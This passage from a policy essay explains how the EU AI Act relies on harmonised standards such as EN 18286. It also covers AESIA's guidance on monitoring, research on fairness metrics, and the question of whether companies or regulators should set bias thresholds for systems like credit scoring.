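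Following a standard is voluntary, but once the Commission has listed it in the EU's Official Journal, a system that conforms to it is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. A regulator can still show that the system breaks the law, but the company doesn't have to justify its whole approach. This lets legislators state general aims and leave the technical details to specialists, whose work the Commission reviews before it gains legal effect.

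In May 2023, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to deliver the standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. By October 2026, only one standard was listed in the Official Journal. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* records that the two bodies adopted it, as EN 18286:2026, on 12 July. The Commission's decision listing it took effect on 14 October.

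EN 18286 covers a company's quality management system, meaning its internal procedures for building and checking AI. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says the standard applies to any sector and belongs to a broader set of standards. A credit-scoring company that follows it can benefit from the presumption of conformity for its procedures, but not for the fairness or accuracy of its score. The company could have excellent procedures and still check its score against a limit that is much too loose.

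The standard on bias is still a draft. The AI Standards Hub's *CEN/CLC ISO/IEC/TR 24027:2023* lists it as prEN 18283, "Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems", and "pr" means draft. According to European Parliament Research, every standard except the one on quality management was still in development in October. Until the Commission lists a standard on bias, companies cannot gain the presumption of conformity by following one. Even a finished standard might explain how to measure bias without setting a maximum.

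Agreement on how to define and reduce bias is hard to reach because the question is partly political. *Standardised bias* argues that existing international documents on bias avoid it. European committees have some advantage because EU fundamental rights give them a legal starting point. But those rights don't determine whether a lender should equalise approval rates or error rates, and engineers on a standards committee have no special authority to decide that.

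This makes it important to know who sits on the committees and what they discuss. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, opened an inquiry after a complaint from Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group concerned about the openness of the process. On 27 November 2026 the Ombudsman asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

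General-purpose models have separate rules. The Commission hasn't requested standards for them and instead points companies to a Code of Practice, but following the code doesn't create a presumption of conformity.

### Advice from the Spanish regulator

Until the standards are ready, companies can use guidance such as a monitoring manual from AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervision agency. This guidance isn't binding and predates the Omnibus, but it is much more specific than Article 72. Under the manual, the provider chooses indicators based on its risk assessment, records them automatically, sets a normal range for each and alerts named staff when one leaves that range. The indicators cover the AI itself, the computers it runs on, what users do and security. In one example, an insulin pump that normally makes about 45 predictions a minute suddenly makes 3,640. Staff receive an alert, review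 the records and write an incident report.

AESIA also recommends keeping every test result, because a system can get steadily worse without crossing its limit. In its example, a system with a minimum accuracy of 98% scores 99.8%, 99.6% and 99.2% in successive tests. All three pass, but the second fall is twice the first. If the falls kept doubling, the system would fail the fifth test with 96.8%, and a company that checked only whether each test passed would have no warning until then.

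For decisions that are hard to check, such as promotions, AESIA suggests a control sample. Human-resources staff assess some employees without the software, and the company compares their decisions with the software's. The staff's decisions can also provide training data that the software hasn't influenced. Retraining the software only on people it had selected would increasingly reinforce its original pattern of selection. But a control sample shows only whether the software's decisions match the staff's. In Amsterdam, the caseworkers whose judgement would have served as the comparison were biased too. A lender can run a better test by approving a small random sample of the applicants its score would reject and seeing who repays, though it would lose money on some of them.

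Another of AESIA's examples is less convincing. In it, an alert about a change in employees' ethnic mix prompts a team to investigate, and the team finds that the promotion software has learned a bias from old data. But such a bias could be there from the first day, when the inputs look normal. To find it reliably, the company would have to compare the software's decisions across groups from the start.

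The manual also explains "96% accuracy" as meaning that 96 of every 100 employees recommended for promotion deserved it, which is precision, not accuracy. Suppose 200 of 1,000 employees deserve promotion, and the software recommends 100 people, 96 of them correctly. Its precision is 96%, but its accuracy is 89.2%, and it misses more than half of the deserving employees. AESIA does warn that the 96% leaves out errors among people who weren't promoted. The mix-up may come from translation, since the Spanish version of the Act uses *precisión* for accuracy. Still, two companies could declare "96% accuracy" under Article 15 and mean different things, so the Act's requirement to name the metric matters.

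### What research can supply

Companies have many metrics to choose from. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby et al., 2025) collects 791 measures from 257 computing papers, all meant to assess whether AI follows ethical principles. About 90% of the measures fall under four of the paper's 11 principles.

| Principle | Measures | Share of all 791 |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 367 | 46.4% |
| Transparency | 167 | 21.1% |
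| Privacy | 112 | 14.2% |
| Trust | 84 | 10.6% |

The other seven principles, which include dignity, responsibility and sustainability, had 79 measures between them. Some measures count under more than one principle.

The papers are much less helpful for setting limits. Rismani and colleagues found that many measures come with little guidance on what value should lead someone to change a system or stop using it. Some measures have a criterion, such as equal approval rates for every group, but real groups almost never have exactly equal rates. A company still has to decide whether a gap of 1, 3 or 10 percentage points is acceptable, and Article 9 requires it to decide before testing.

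Most of the measures also examine a single part of a system. For example, 87.5% of the fairness measures assess the model or its output. They would detect a model that rates women as too risky, but could miss a loan officer who overrides its score more often for men. Rismani and colleagues argue that harm often comes from how the parts interact, and they want measurement to respond to changes over time. Their main search ended in August 2023, so newer work may have filled some of these gaps.

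Naveed and colleagues found that, in research on monitoring, technical matters such as drift and model performance get far more attention, and have more mature tools, than responsible use, which includes fairness. A company can therefore find hundreds of ways to measure fairness once and well-tested tools for monitoring accuracy continuously, but much less help with monitoring fairness continuously. Article 72 calls for continuous fairness monitoring because the provider has to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements, including those on bias. Naveed and colleagues also found few monitoring tools that are automated and easy to customise, and a tendency to overlook the difficulties practitioners face.

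Missing limits are a problem in companies as well as in research papers. *ComplianceAtlas* (Driouich, Cao and colleagues, 2026) presents an AI tool that finds gaps in a company's answers to a compliance questionnaire. Its categories include systems that have metrics but no formal limit, systems tested only in the laboratory, and systems without live monitoring. Seven of the nine systems in the study had gaps in more than one of the four areas covered (accuracy, robustness, logging and human oversight), but nine systems are too few to show how common such gaps are.

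Driouich and colleagues count a limit such as "better than baseline" as a gap because they think the Act requires an absolute figure. Their reading is stricter than Article 9, which requires only that thresholds be "appropriate to the intended purpose". A relative limit can be reasonable when a score has no natural scale, as with chatbot sycophancy. It is a poor choice for credit scoring, because a company could meet it with a system only slightly less biased than a very biased predecessor.

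### Who should set the limit

Under the Act, a company with a biased credit-scoring system could choose the definition of fairness on which the system performs best, set a loose limit and then meet it. A competitor that set a stricter limit would be more likely to exceed it and have to correct its product. The Act therefore gives companies some reason to set themselves weak standards, which frontier AI companies can also do when they write their own safety frameworks.

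The best argument for leaving the choice to companies is that no single limit fits every use. Software that screens scans for cancer should accept many false alarms to avoid missing a tumour, while a fraud check that sends investigators to people's homes should accept far fewer. Even a single product, Epic's revised sepsis model, needed a different threshold at each hospital system. An EU-wide limit would be impossible for some systems to meet and trivial for others. Legislators would also be slow to update it as the technology improved.

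That is a strong argument against a single limit for every use, but it doesn't show that each company should choose its own. Regulators could set separate limits for credit scoring, hiring and welfare, or set a default and let companies depart from it if they publish their reasons. The four-fifths rule has worked roughly like a default in American hiring.

*Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* compares the EU's binding duties with NIST's voluntary framework. Both leave organisations to choose their metrics and decide how much risk to accept. But once the EU's high-risk rules apply, a company that sets no limit on risk will be breaking the law.

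European regulators will have some power over the limit a company chooses, because they can reject one that isn't "appropriate". To make a convincing case, they need other limits or benchmarks to compare it with. Article 15 tells the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. The bias standard may eventually help too, but published limits would help sooner. The Act doesn't clearly require a company to publish the largest gap between groups that it will tolerate. If every seller of credit scores had to do so, a regulator could ask a company that allows a gap of 10 points why its competitors allow only 3.
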